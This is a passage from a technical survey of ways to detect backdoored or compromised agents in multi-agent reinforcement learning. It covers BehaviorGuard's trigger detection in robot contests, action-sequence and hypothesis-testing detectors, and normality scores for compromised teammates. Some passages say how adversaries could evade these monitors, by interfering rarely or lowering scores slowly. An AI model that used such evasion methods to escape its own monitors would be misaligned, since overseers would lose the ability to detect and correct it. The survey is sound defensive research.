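This value is large when the defender often jumps between common and rare amounts of drift. Yu and colleagues argue that activating a backdoor causes such abrupt changes as the two players react to each other.

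However, the rate could rise without any abrupt change. Squeezing the same scores into half the range doubles both their density and the differences in density between steps, provided that the bumps in the density estimate shrink in proportion. The density change rate may therefore partly measure how tightly the drift scores cluster. Yu and colleagues could test this by comparing this rate with the variance of the drift scores, which ignores their order.

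BehaviorGuard converts each number into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its clean average, and combines them:

score = w₁ z_drift + w₂ z_tail + w₃ z_change

The detector flags an episode if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs. The single-agent version gives the first two terms a weight of 1/√2 each and omits the third. Yu and colleagues don't give the weights for contests or explain how they chose them. If they tuned the weights on triggered episodes, the results would overstate how well the detector handles an unknown backdoor.

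### Correcting the defender's actions

The combined score describes a whole episode, so it may come too late to prevent a loss. BehaviorGuard also has a guard that acts during play. It activates when the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row. If steps were independent, about one in 3.2 million sequences of five clean steps would activate it. Successive movements are correlated, so false activations must be more common than that, but they did little harm in clean games. With the guard running, the win rate went from 48.7% to 51.0% in You Shall Not Pass, from 33.0% to 33.3% in Sumo Humans and from 49.9% to 49.4% in Run to Goal, a race between two four-legged robots.

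While active, the guard replaces the defender's chosen action with a reference action half the time. The reference is the most typical action at the same time step in clean play, whatever the current situation. This is reasonable in an Atari game where episodes closely resemble each other, but less so in wrestling, where the defender may be standing at step 50 in one episode and falling at step 50 in the next. Surprisingly, this crude correction still works in contests, possibly because it delays the defender's failure until the network's memory of the trigger fades.

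### Results in three contests

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes of each contest, using Wang and colleagues' backdoor attack. They also tested it without the density change rate, and with that rate alone. The true positive rates below are for a false positive rate of 1%. The last column is the defender's win rate when the opponent uses the trigger and the guard is on.

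| Game | Detector | AUC | True positive rate | Win rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Full | 0.98 | 92% | 50.2% |
| | Drift and tail only | 0.84 | 52% | 34.0% |
| | Density change only | 0.93 | 78% | 45.0% |
| Sumo Humans | Full | 0.96 | 88% | 37.0% |
| | Drift and tail only | 0.80 | 45% | 26.0% |
| | Density change only | 0.90 | 72% | 32.0% |
| Run to Goal | Full | 0.97 | 90% | 50.8% |
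| | Drift and tail only | 0.82 | 50% | 36.0% |
| | Density change only | 0.92 | 75% | 45.0% |

Without the guard, the trigger cut the win rate to 18.3% in You Shall Not Pass, 15.9% in Sumo Humans and 18.8% in Run to Goal. The full version restored it to the clean level or slightly above. The drift and tail terms alone recovered only 52% to 59% of the loss and missed about half the triggered episodes. The density change rate alone did better than drift and tail combined, so BehaviorGuard's success in contests depends heavily on its least understood term.

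A false positive rate of 1% means 10 false alarms in 1,000 clean episodes. With so few false alarms, the true rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even 1% can be too high where adversaries are rare, and BehaviorGuard's own threshold would allow about 5%.

Yu and colleagues also compared BehaviorGuard with SHINE, a method that reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. BehaviorGuard did clearly better only in Run to Goal, where the defender won 49.7% of triggered games, against 45.2% with SHINE. In the other two contests, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. But BehaviorGuard was much faster. In single-agent games, calibrating it and playing 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

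The contest results are hard to interpret. The drift formula needs a list of actions with a probability for each, but the robots choose continuous joint forces. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they applied the formula to these forces, and they list continuous actions as future work for the method that corrects the defender's behaviour.

The source of the clean baseline is also unclear. The paper describes its detection results both as identifying when a trigger is active and as separating clean policies from backdoored ones. A defender who has only the tampered policy can record it in games without the trigger, but any permanent bias that the backdoor causes then becomes part of the baseline. This defender can detect the backdoor when it activates but not while it is dormant. Detecting a dormant backdoor would require recordings of a trusted policy for the same task, and a defender who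 had that policy could use it instead.

### An earlier detector based on successive actions

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Action Distribution Divergence Detector, which also monitors the defender's actions. It was designed for a different attack, in which the adversary slightly alters the images that an Atari agent receives. The detector needs only the sequence of actions that the agent chooses, not their probabilities.

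The agent first plays 12 normal episodes, from which the detector estimates the probability of each action given the previous one. The agent then plays 24 more, and Tekgul and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities in a normal episode depart from the learned ones. They set a threshold at a high percentile of these divergences. In later games, the detector keeps updating the current episode's probabilities and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a window of steps.

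The order of actions can reveal an attack that leaves their frequencies unchanged. Suppose an agent switches between left and right on nine moves out of ten, but an attack makes it switch only half the time. It still moves left and right equally often, but the divergence of the new switching pattern from the old one is 0.51.

Tekgul and colleagues tested five attacks on three types of agent in three games. In Pong, the detector had perfect precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and perfect recall (the true positive rate). In Freeway, both scores were perfect for 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, but recall fell as low as 0.5 in the other three, where the attack changed few actions. The detector did worst in Breakout, where attacked games sometimes ended after as few as 112 steps, before the estimated pattern had settled. For one combination, precision and recall were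 both 0.2. Each score comes from ten episodes, and Tekgul and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best balance of precision and recall, so performance against a new attack could be lower.

They acknowledge that the detector assumes interference throughout an episode. An adversary could escape detection by interfering less often, though this would make the attack less effective, or by altering only a few states to steer the agent towards a chosen outcome.

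The detector is also too slow for the backdoors in the robot contests. It skips the first 60 to 400 steps, depending on the game and the agent, because its early estimates are unstable. Most of the triggered contests that Wang and colleagues sampled lasted only 60 to 70 steps. BehaviorGuard can act sooner because it compares each step with a fixed baseline and doesn't have to estimate a new pattern first.

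### Late alarms and unknown intent

A detector that monitors the defender's actions can respond only after the trigger has taken effect. Guo and colleagues found that a failing policy is hard to recognise from its rewards at first, and they recommend waiting at least 40 steps. Action probabilities should change sooner, but BehaviorGuard still activates only after five suspicious steps in a row, and Yu and colleagues don't report how long after a trigger this happens. The recovered win rates suggest that it is usually fast enough in these contests, but five steps would be too many in a task where one wrong action does irreversible damage.

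*PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises existing defences that need later time steps before they can judge the current one. It proposes checking each step as it happens, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. This could shorten the delay between a harmful action and the alarm.

Faster detection would not reveal whether the opponent was sent to trigger the backdoor. In Sumo Humans, Guo and colleagues found that tampered players were likely to fail whenever the opponent moved abnormally, and even an untrained opponent could make them fail. They suggest that the players had overfitted to normal opponents. A clumsy opponent could therefore cause the same alarm as one sent to exploit the backdoor. An unfamiliar opponent might also change an untampered defender's actions, and Yu and colleagues warn that their baseline may need recalibrating for new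 opponents.

The opponent's intent makes little difference to a guard that only corrects the defender's actions. Intent matters if the goal is to exclude or punish the opponent, and the defender's own action probabilities are not enough to establish it. Repeated use of the same moves against this defender but not against others would be more relevant evidence.

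## Repeated games: testing a stated model of the other player

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and see each other's moves. A defender may have a specific model of how the other player chooses moves, perhaps because the two have met before. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) ask how the defender can tell from play alone that this model is wrong. They treat the model as a hypothesis π* about the other player's policy. A human expert could write this hypothesis, or the defender could learn it from past games, for instance with a neural network that predicts another agent's actions.

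### Why Bayesian updating can't reject every hypothesis

The usual tool for this kind of uncertainty is Bayesian updating. The defender lists several possible behaviours, called types, and gives each a prior probability. After every move, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability of that move under that type, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because of the rescaling, one type loses probability only when another gains it, so the defender can never reject all its types at once.

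Suppose the defender considers two types equally likely. Type A advances, holds and retreats with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and type B with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The opponent retreats ten times in a row. Each retreat doubles the odds in favour of type A, so the defender becomes 99.9% sure it faces type A. Yet type A has only a one in ten billion chance of retreating ten times in a row.

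*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) describes posterior probabilities as measures of relative likelihood, which carry no information about truth. A type is ruled out only if the other player makes a move that has zero probability under that type. The defender can still test the whole set of types at once, because the average of their predictions, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is a single hypothesis.

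The paper uses five rounds of play, in which agent 1 tries to predict agent 2, to show why such a test needs some thought. The last column here is the predicted probability of agent 2's actual action divided by the predicted probability of its most probable action.

| Round | Agent 2's move | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 |
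| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 |

Every move had a positive probability under agent 1's hypothesis, so agent 1 can't reject the hypothesis outright. But only one of the five moves was the most probable one, and agent 1 has to decide whether that happened by chance or because the hypothesis is wrong.

### Three ways to score the record

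A score function turns a record of moves and predictions into one number. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three of them. The first is the average of the last column:

z₁ = (1/t) Σ p(observed action) / p(most probable action)

Kazari and colleagues later built their normality score from the same ratio, with a logarithm added. In the table, z₁ is 0.47, while an agent that followed the hypothesis would average 0.81. Listing all 162 possible runs shows that such an agent would score 0.47 or lower with probability 0.34%.

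The second score compares the predicted probability of the observed action with that of an action a drawn at random from the hypothesis:

z₂ = (1/t) Σ (1 − E|p(observed action) − p(a)|)

It comes to 0.77 here, against an expected 0.86. The third score ignores the order of events and measures how far the overall frequencies overlap with the average predictions:

z₃ = Σₐ min(observed frequency of a, average predicted probability of a)

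Agent 2 played the three actions in 20%, 40% and 40% of rounds, and the model's average predictions were 32%, 22% and 46%. The overlap is 0.82, which is unremarkable after five rounds. However, Agent 2 often played the actions in different rounds than the model predicted, which a count over the whole record does not show.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ask that a score be consistent, meaning that when an agent follows π*, no other hypothesis has a higher expected score than π*. They list z₁ as consistent, but it doesn't meet this definition, because a hypothesis that gives every action the same probability gets a z₁ of 1 whatever the agent does, and the true hypothesis usually gets less. This doesn't undermine the test, which only compares scores calculated under one hypothesis. But when that hypothesis gives every action the same probability, z₁ and z₂ equal 1 for every possible record, so only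 z₃ is useful.

Ideally, a score would reach its maximum for the true hypothesis and no other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy don't know whether such a score exists in general, so they combine several imperfect ones.

### The test statistic and its learned distribution

For a long game, the defender can't list every possible run. It simulates some instead. At each round, the algorithm draws an imaginary move from the hypothesis, given the real history up to that point. The imaginary moves form a run â, which serves as a point of comparison. The test statistic for any run x is

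T(x, â) = (1/t) Σ_τ Σₖ wₖ (zₖ(x, τ) − zₖ(â, τ))

where zₖ(x, τ) is the kth score of the first τ moves of x, and the weights wₖ are equal.

The algorithm also draws N further runs from the hypothesis and computes T for each, to measure how much T varies by chance when the hypothesis is true. It fits a skew-normal distribution to these N values, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. Early in a game the values of T are often skewed, and a normal curve fits them poorly.

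Finally, the algorithm computes q, the value of T for the moves that the other agent really made, and compares the height of the fitted curve f at q with its height at its peak μ:

p ≈ f(q) / f(μ)

The defender rejects the hypothesis if p is below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in most of the experiments. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call this ratio a p-value, but an ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. They use the ratio because that probability is awkward to calculate for a skew-normal curve. If the curve is symmetrical, the ratio falls below 0.01 when q is more than about 3.03 standard deviations from the peak. This happens by chance about 0.24% of the time, so the test rejects a true hypothesis less often than the nominal 1%.

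Fitting a curve also saves computation. If the algorithm only ranked q among 50 simulated values, it could never get a p-value below about 2%. The curve can give smaller p-values without more simulations, although their accuracy depends on the skew-normal shape being right in the tails.

### The asymptotic guarantee

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that if the hypothesis is correct, the scores stay within fixed bounds, and the total variance of the terms in T keeps growing, then the standardised sum of those terms approaches a normal distribution as the game gets longer. The skew-normal family includes every normal distribution, so the fitted curve can take this shape. If the variance stops growing, the hypothesis eventually predicts every move with certainty, and a single move that differs from the prediction refutes it.

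The proof treats the terms for successive rounds as independent, but in the algorithm they overlap, since the scores after 100 and 101 rounds share 100 moves. The conclusion probably still holds for z₁ and z₂, because T is then a weighted sum with one term per move, but z₃ doesn't have that form. This matters less in practice because the algorithm learns the distribution from simulated runs and doesn't assume that it is normal.

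The defender must also know which actions are available to the other agent. Any information private to the other agent, such as its payoff, must either follow with certainty from what the defender has seen or be part of the hypothesis. A robot with noisy sensors would often violate this second condition. The guarantee covers only a correct hypothesis, so it doesn't ensure that the defender will reject a false one.

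### Accuracy in the experiments

In the first experiments, the agents ignored each other, and each followed a sequence of randomly generated probability distributions over its actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried 2, 10 and 20 actions and simulated 1,000 games of 10,000 rounds for each setting. The hypothesis was correct in half of the games and a randomly chosen wrong one in the other half.

Accuracy, the share of rounds in which the test gave the right answer, was often close to 100% and did not generally fall as the number of actions rose. The exceptions all involved z₃. Used alone, z₃ did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because the average of many random distributions is close to even, so any two agents of this kind have nearly the same overall action frequencies. Combining z₃ with z₂ solved the problem for two actions, but with more actions the defender needed much more evidence.

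With ten simulated runs, accuracy averaged 90%. Fifty runs raised accuracy by up to 10%, and a hundred brought almost no further gain. With 20 actions, 100 runs and all three scores, a round took less than a millisecond on a desktop processor, or less than ten milliseconds when the algorithm refitted the curve. The algorithm refits less often as the game goes on, about 200 times in 10,000 rounds.

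A test that is right in 99.5% of rounds still rejects a true hypothesis in 50 rounds out of 10,000, so a defender who acts on the first rejection would be responding to a false alarm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest changing the hypothesis if the test rejects it persistently, and treat the p-value as one piece of evidence among several.

The test did worse when the other agent reacted to the defender. These experiments used 78 two-player games with two actions per player, and three kinds of agent: decision trees that always respond the same way to the same history, neural networks that respond at random with learned probabilities, and a hybrid group that included agents that punish certain moves. Accuracy was generally good for correct hypotheses but mixed for wrong ones, whichever scores the researchers used.

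The cause was a lack of evidence. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the defender first defects, and then defects forever. If the defender never defects, this opponent's record is identical to that of one who always cooperates. No score function can separate the two, because they behave differently only after the defender defects.

When the researchers made the defender move at random, accuracy improved considerably, most for the decision trees. It stayed relatively low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost the same action probabilities. Small differences take very long to detect. Even a defender who knew the exact alternative would need about 15,000 rounds on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that an opponent plays 51:49 rather than 50:50.

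Exploring with random moves is also risky, because a single defection permanently ends cooperation with the punishing opponent. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that methods that deliberately choose informative moves need much more computation and restrict the hypotheses to simple forms.

### Comparing frequencies over a window

Older methods test simpler hypotheses by counting moves. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) studies players who test their beliefs about each other against recent play. In the simplest version, described in *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006), a player records how often the opponent used each action over the last s rounds. The player keeps its hypothesis about the opponent if those frequencies are not too improbable under it, and otherwise draws a new one at random. When everyone follows this rule with suitable settings,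 most of the time play stays close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME*, divide the game into blocks of rounds called epochs. At the end of each epoch, their algorithm tests whether every player has been following an equilibrium computed in advance. It accepts this if

maxₐ |observed frequency of a − equilibrium probability of a| < ε

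It can also compare the frequencies with those of the previous epoch to test whether the other players are stationary, meaning they use the same probabilities in every round.

A fixed ε leads to false alarms and missed deviations in a long game. Suppose the equilibrium is to play two actions equally often, an epoch lasts 100 rounds and ε is 0.1. A player who follows the equilibrium exactly still fails the test in 5.7% of epochs, and has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 50 epochs. The algorithm also can't detect a player whose probabilities differ from the equilibrium by less than ε.

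Conitzer and Sandholm solve both problems by lowering ε while making the epochs longer. If each epoch in the example is 16 times as long as the last and ε halves each time, then by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis stays below one third, however long the game lasts. But longer epochs slow detection, since the fourth would last 409,600 rounds and an opponent who changed strategy near its start would not be tested again until the epoch ended.

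Frequency counts also miss behaviour that depends on what has just happened. A player using *tit-for-tat*, a well-known strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, repeats the opponent's last move, so its overall frequencies match the opponent's. *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) deals with players whose next move depends only on the last K rounds. Its algorithm keeps a separate count for each recent history and builds one model for each possible memory length up to a limit. It then chooses the shortest model whose predictions differ from those of the longer models by no more than sampling error. The algorithm needs many examples of each history that can occur, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with memory length. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, a memory of three rounds gives 729.

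An easier remedy is to add a test of the order of actions. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) combines a chi-squared test of frequencies with a runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of the same action. If a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the frequencies are even, so the chi-squared test doesn't detect the pattern. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's three scores do little better if the hypothesis is that the player chooses each action with probability one third. But 50 rounds of cycling contain 50 runs, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the average of about 34 for random play with the same frequencies.

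Ganzfried applied the combined test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. It rejected the hypothesis of independent, evenly random play for 195 of them. The runs test alone accounted for 168 of these rejections, so a defender who counted only frequencies would have missed most of the predictable players. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were following the random strategy. This is too strong, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it, and 50 rounds are too few to reveal small biases.

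### Detecting a switch of strategy

An opponent may follow the defender's hypothesis for a while and then change strategy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's statistic, T, is badly suited to detecting the change because it averages scores that are themselves averages over the whole game so far. If the opponent switches after 1,000 rounds and the defender runs the test 100 rounds later, the last 100 moves carry 0.43% of the weight in T for z₁ and z₂, less than the opening move alone. After another 900 rounds, the new strategy accounts for half of the record but only 15% of the weight. A defender who expects switches should restart the test regularly or use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) instead.

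Other methods look directly for switches in the opponent's strategy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes several, including DriftER and BPR+, for opponents who alternate between a few fixed strategies. DriftER monitors how often its model of the opponent makes wrong predictions, and has been proven to detect a switch with high probability. BPR+ infers a switch from a drop in its own performance. It keeps the old model, so it doesn't have to learn again if the opponent returns to the same strategy.

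DriftER needs a period in which the opponent stays the same so that it can learn a model. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) similarly says that earlier methods generally assume the opponent keeps each strategy for several episodes. It proposes continuously updating an estimate of the model's error and changing the defender's response when the estimate indicates a switch.

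Opponents that change policy often remain difficult to detect. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), an agent tried to detect how cooperative its opponent was while the opponent changed policy every 50 to 200 episodes in one game and every 100 to 500 in another. Detection was less accurate when the opponent switched more often. The agent needed several episodes to recognise a change, and by the time it had adjusted, the opponent might have changed again. It still earned more on average than it would have by always cooperating.

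An opponent can also switch strategies in response to the defender. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) introduces Bayes-ToMoP, which allows for opponents who are trying to identify the defender's strategy. It can learn a new response when the opponent uses a strategy that is not in its library. It works only for two-player games, and the paper lists speeding up the learning of new responses as future work.

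### After a rejection

A rejection shows that the defender's model of the other player is wrong, but not that the player is hostile. The defender may have fitted its model to too few games. The 195 people whom Ganzfried's test rejected were trying to win an ordinary game, and their predictable play made them easier to beat.

One reasonable response is to look for a better model, as Foster and Young's players do. The defender must still choose its moves in the meantime, and it can protect itself by playing for its security value. This is the highest expected payoff that it can guarantee whatever the others do:

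security value = max over own strategies of (min over others' strategies of expected payoff)

The strategy that achieves it is called the maximin strategy, and a linear program can find it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the maximin strategy plays each action with probability one third, which guarantees an average payoff of 0.

Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm instead falls back to its precomputed equilibrium and discards everything it has learned. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the security value. In other games it may do well only if the other players keep to the equilibrium too, so it offers less protection against an adversary.

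Caution can lower the defender's score if the other player is harmless. In Chakraborty and Stone's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 1. The maximin strategy is to defect, which guarantees 2. A defender who stops cooperating with a cooperative partner because of a false alarm therefore loses at least a point per round once the partner starts to defect as well.

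Ganzfried proposes almost the opposite response. His defender plays an equilibrium strategy until the test finds that the opponent has departed from equilibrium, and then starts to exploit the opponent's apparent weakness. This gains points against a player who is bad at the game, but a deceptive opponent could play badly at first and then punish the defender for trying to exploit it. The defender can limit the damage by exploiting only part of the time. Against someone who seems always to play rock, it could play paper in 20% of rounds and follow the maximin strategy in the rest. On average, it would win 0.2 points per round if the opponent does always play rock, and lose at most 0.2 if the opponent is deceiving it.

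The defender can also use its payoffs to decide when to be cautious. In the corrected version of Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, the algorithm periodically compares its average return with its security value. If the return is too low, it plays the maximin strategy until the average recovers. For example, after 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors at an average of −0.2, another 900 rounds at an average of 0 would bring the overall average to −0.02. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* also presents an algorithm that responds near-optimally to opponents with limited memory and guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent.

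This kind of check reacts to losses and requires no judgement about the other player's motives. It also ignores harmless changes in behaviour that would cause a hypothesis test to reject the stated model. But it can act only after the defender has lost something, so it suits games with many low-stakes rounds better than a contest that one bad round can decide.

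## Compromised teammates: predicting what another agent will do

A drop in payoff can signal that something is wrong, but teammates usually share one reward, so the drop doesn't show which of them is responsible. To remove a compromised agent or work around it, the others have to examine what each agent does. They have an advantage over a player facing a stranger, because the team's designers can record its normal play before any attack. Kazari and colleagues used such recordings in a 2023 study of agents that choose from a list of actions and a 2025 study of agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint.

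### What a compromised teammate does

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a trained team through a single member. They trained a policy to minimise the team's long-term reward, then altered that member's observations so that it would follow the policy. An adversary can also control the member's actions directly.

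*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares corrupting agents' observations with controlling an agent directly in a combat game. Agents with corrupted observations still seemed to be trying to play normally, but their actions became chaotic. The agent under direct control hid behind its team while the others fought. Its behaviour affected its teammates' decisions, and they lost. Once they were all dead, it walked forward and the enemy quickly killed it.

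Teammates see only the actions in either case, so one detector can cover both attacks. Lin and colleagues suggested that each agent estimate the values the other agents assign to their actions and use the estimates to identify malicious agents. Later detectors predict the actions instead of their values.

Lischke, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector from LSTM networks, a type of recurrent network suited to long sequences. One network learns to label situations as normal or anomalous from roughly equal numbers of each. Situations that it labels normal go to further networks, which predict each agent's action from recent states and the whole team's recent actions. The detector accepts a situation only if the predicted probability of every agent's actual action was above a fixed cut-off, which is 0.10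 in games with five possible actions.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, this detector found 98.5% of anomalies when the adversary interfered throughout the episode, and 90% of its alarms were correct. When the adversary interfered a quarter of the time, the detector still found 91% of anomalies, but only 39% of its alarms were correct. Lischke and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training on balanced data and testing on unbalanced data.

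The fixed cut-off may also contribute. If an agent's five actions have probabilities 0.75, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04, it will choose one of the last four on a quarter of its moves, and the detector will flag it each time. A defender can avoid this by adding up the evidence from many steps before deciding. The detector also needs examples of attacks and the observations of every agent, which a team may not have in the field.

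### Predicting discrete actions

The detector in the 2023 study needs no examples of attacks, and each agent uses only what it observes itself. Once the team's policies are fixed, the agents play 20,000 ordinary episodes. Kazari and colleagues use these episodes to train a recurrent network for each ordered pair of agents. The network for observer i and teammate j takes i's observations and actions so far and outputs a probability for every action j might take next. A team of N agents needs N(N − 1) networks, or 90 for a team of ten.

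As described earlier, the normality score is an average of

z = log(p(action taken) / p(most probable action))

The observer takes this average over the last w steps, or over the whole episode so far if fewer than w steps have passed, and flags the teammate as soon as the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose an adversary has taken over a soldier in a combat game. The soldier can fire, advance, retreat or hold its position, and it keeps away from the fight for four steps.

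| Step | Predicted probabilities of fire, advance, retreat, hold | Action taken | z | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Retreat | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | Retreat | −1.79 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | Retreat | −3.81 | −1.87 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | Hold | −3.81 | −2.35 |

With a threshold of −1.5, the observer raises an alarm at step 3. The first retreat has no effect on the score because the network gave all four actions equal probability. The third has a large effect because the network gave firing a probability of 0.9. A soldier that followed the predicted probabilities would average about −0.30 over these four steps.

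However, an ordinary soldier's score also depends on the situation. The soldier's expected z is 0 at step 1, −0.58 at step 2 and −0.31 at steps 3 and 4. Because the threshold is the same in every situation, it has to be low enough to avoid flagging ordinary play where it scores badly, which makes the detector less sensitive everywhere else.

Under the standard theory of change detection, a team should use a likelihood ratio instead of a normality score. Dán (2025) points out in *From Pixels to Policies* that the team can't compute this ratio, because it requires an action's probability under an attack nobody has seen yet. The normality score requires only probabilities under normal behavior.

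### Accuracy and speed in four games

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft II battles, one between teams of five units and one between teams of ten. They also used Tag, in which three predators chase a prey, and a foraging game in which five agents collect four food items on an 8 × 8 grid. They chose one agent in each team to be compromised and counted an attack as detected when any teammate flagged that agent. They ran 400 episodes for each attack. Each AUC below is for a score averaged over the episode so far.

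| Attack | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Tag | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Corrupted observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

The attack with direct control of an agent's actions picks the most damaging ones and doesn't try to conceal them. If it makes a StarCraft unit hide while its team fights, as in the earlier combat study, near-perfect detection is unsurprising. After 400 episodes without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would matter in a team that is rarely attacked.

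In the ten-unit battle, the team detected both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to 0. When the attack began at a random moment in the first half of the episode, detection took up to about 20 steps. Episodes in this game last at most 150 steps, so there is usually time to respond.

Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, where episodes last only 25 steps. The predators have five actions, and at the start of a chase the network gives them almost equal probabilities, so even a hostile action scores close to 0. StarCraft units have more than ten actions, and the network often gives some of them a very low probability, so an adversary that picks one of these is detected immediately.

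The best window size balances detection speed against false positives. Suppose ordinary steps average −0.3 and attacked steps average −3, and the attack begins after 60 steps. With a threshold of −1, an average over the whole episode takes 22 attacked steps to raise an alarm, while an average over the last ten steps takes only three. But the ten-step average varies more in ordinary play, so a short window needs a lower threshold to keep the false positive rate down. With a threshold of −2, the ten-step window would take seven steps to raise an alarm.

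In the ten-unit battle, with the false positive rate held at 1%, Kazari and colleagues found that short windows made detection slower overall. Detecting direct control took longer when the attack started later, because the earlier ordinary steps diluted the average. For one adversary that tried to avoid detection, a later start made detection faster. The researchers explain that the normality score is highest at the beginning of an episode, so an adversary that lowers it only slightly takes longer to bring it below the threshold when it starts early in the episode.

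### From lists of actions to continuous forces

Many robots and power systems have continuous actions, so the 2023 method doesn't apply to them directly. A designer could divide each dimension of the action into a few intervals and treat every combination as a separate action, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With three intervals per dimension, a five-dimensional action has 243 combinations and a nine-dimensional one has 19,683, and the network needs a separate output for each.

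In the 2025 study, Kazari and colleagues predict a Gaussian distribution, which needs far fewer outputs. For an action with d dimensions, the mean μ has d numbers and the covariance matrix Σ has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so a five-dimensional action needs 20 outputs and a nine-dimensional one needs 54.

A network that produced the entries of Σ directly could output an impossible matrix, for example one that gives some combination of forces a negative variance. The network therefore outputs a lower triangular matrix L, from which the detector computes

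Σ = L Lᵀ

which is always a valid covariance matrix as long as no diagonal entry of L is zero. The matrix L also gives a convenient way to express how far an action a lies from the prediction:

y = L⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the prediction is right, the d components of y are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of their squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the score for continuous actions is

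z = −½ (y₁² + … + y_d²)

The covariances matter because a robot often moves several joints together. Suppose two forces have a correlation of 0.9, and a teammate applies the first at one standard deviation above its mean and the second at one below. With the full covariance matrix, the squared distance is 20. A model that treats the forces as independent gives 2, which is the average for ordinary play.

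Kazari and colleagues compared the two models on random actions. The full-matrix model had AUCs of 0.99 in a game with walking robots, 0.84 in Tag and 0.67 in a larger game called World Comm. The independent model had AUCs of 0.73, 0.53 and 0.55 in the same games. Models based on the beta and Dirichlet distributions were close to chance in all three.

### The mean and variance of the score

The Gaussian prediction has an advantage over the discrete one, which is that the expected score of an ordinary teammate is the same in every situation. To derive it, note that each component of y has variance 1 and mean 0, so its square has an expected value of 1. There are d such squares, and therefore

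E[z] = −½ × d = −d/2

For the variance, we need the fact that the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable has an expected value of 3. The variance of each square is then 3 − 1² = 2. The components are independent, so their variances add up, and multiplying by −½ multiplies the variance by ¼:

Var(z) = ¼ × 2d = d/2

These results do not depend on the predicted mean or covariance. The score for a teammate with a four-dimensional action should average −2 with a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, whether the network's prediction is confident or uncertain. A detector can therefore look for an attack by checking whether the average score has shifted from this known value.

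The result depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Kazari and colleagues checked by comparing the expected mean with the average score in normal play. In their four games, the average scores were −2.010 (expected −2), −2.490 (expected −2.5), −4.441 (expected −4.5) and −0.508 (expected −0.5).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Multiplying every predicted covariance matrix by a constant c changes the average training loss, up to a constant, to

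d log c + E[yᵀy] / c

This is smallest when c = E[yᵀy]/d. A fully trained network should need no such adjustment, so c = 1 and the average squared distance equals d. The average score will therefore be close to −d/2 even if the actions are far from Gaussian.

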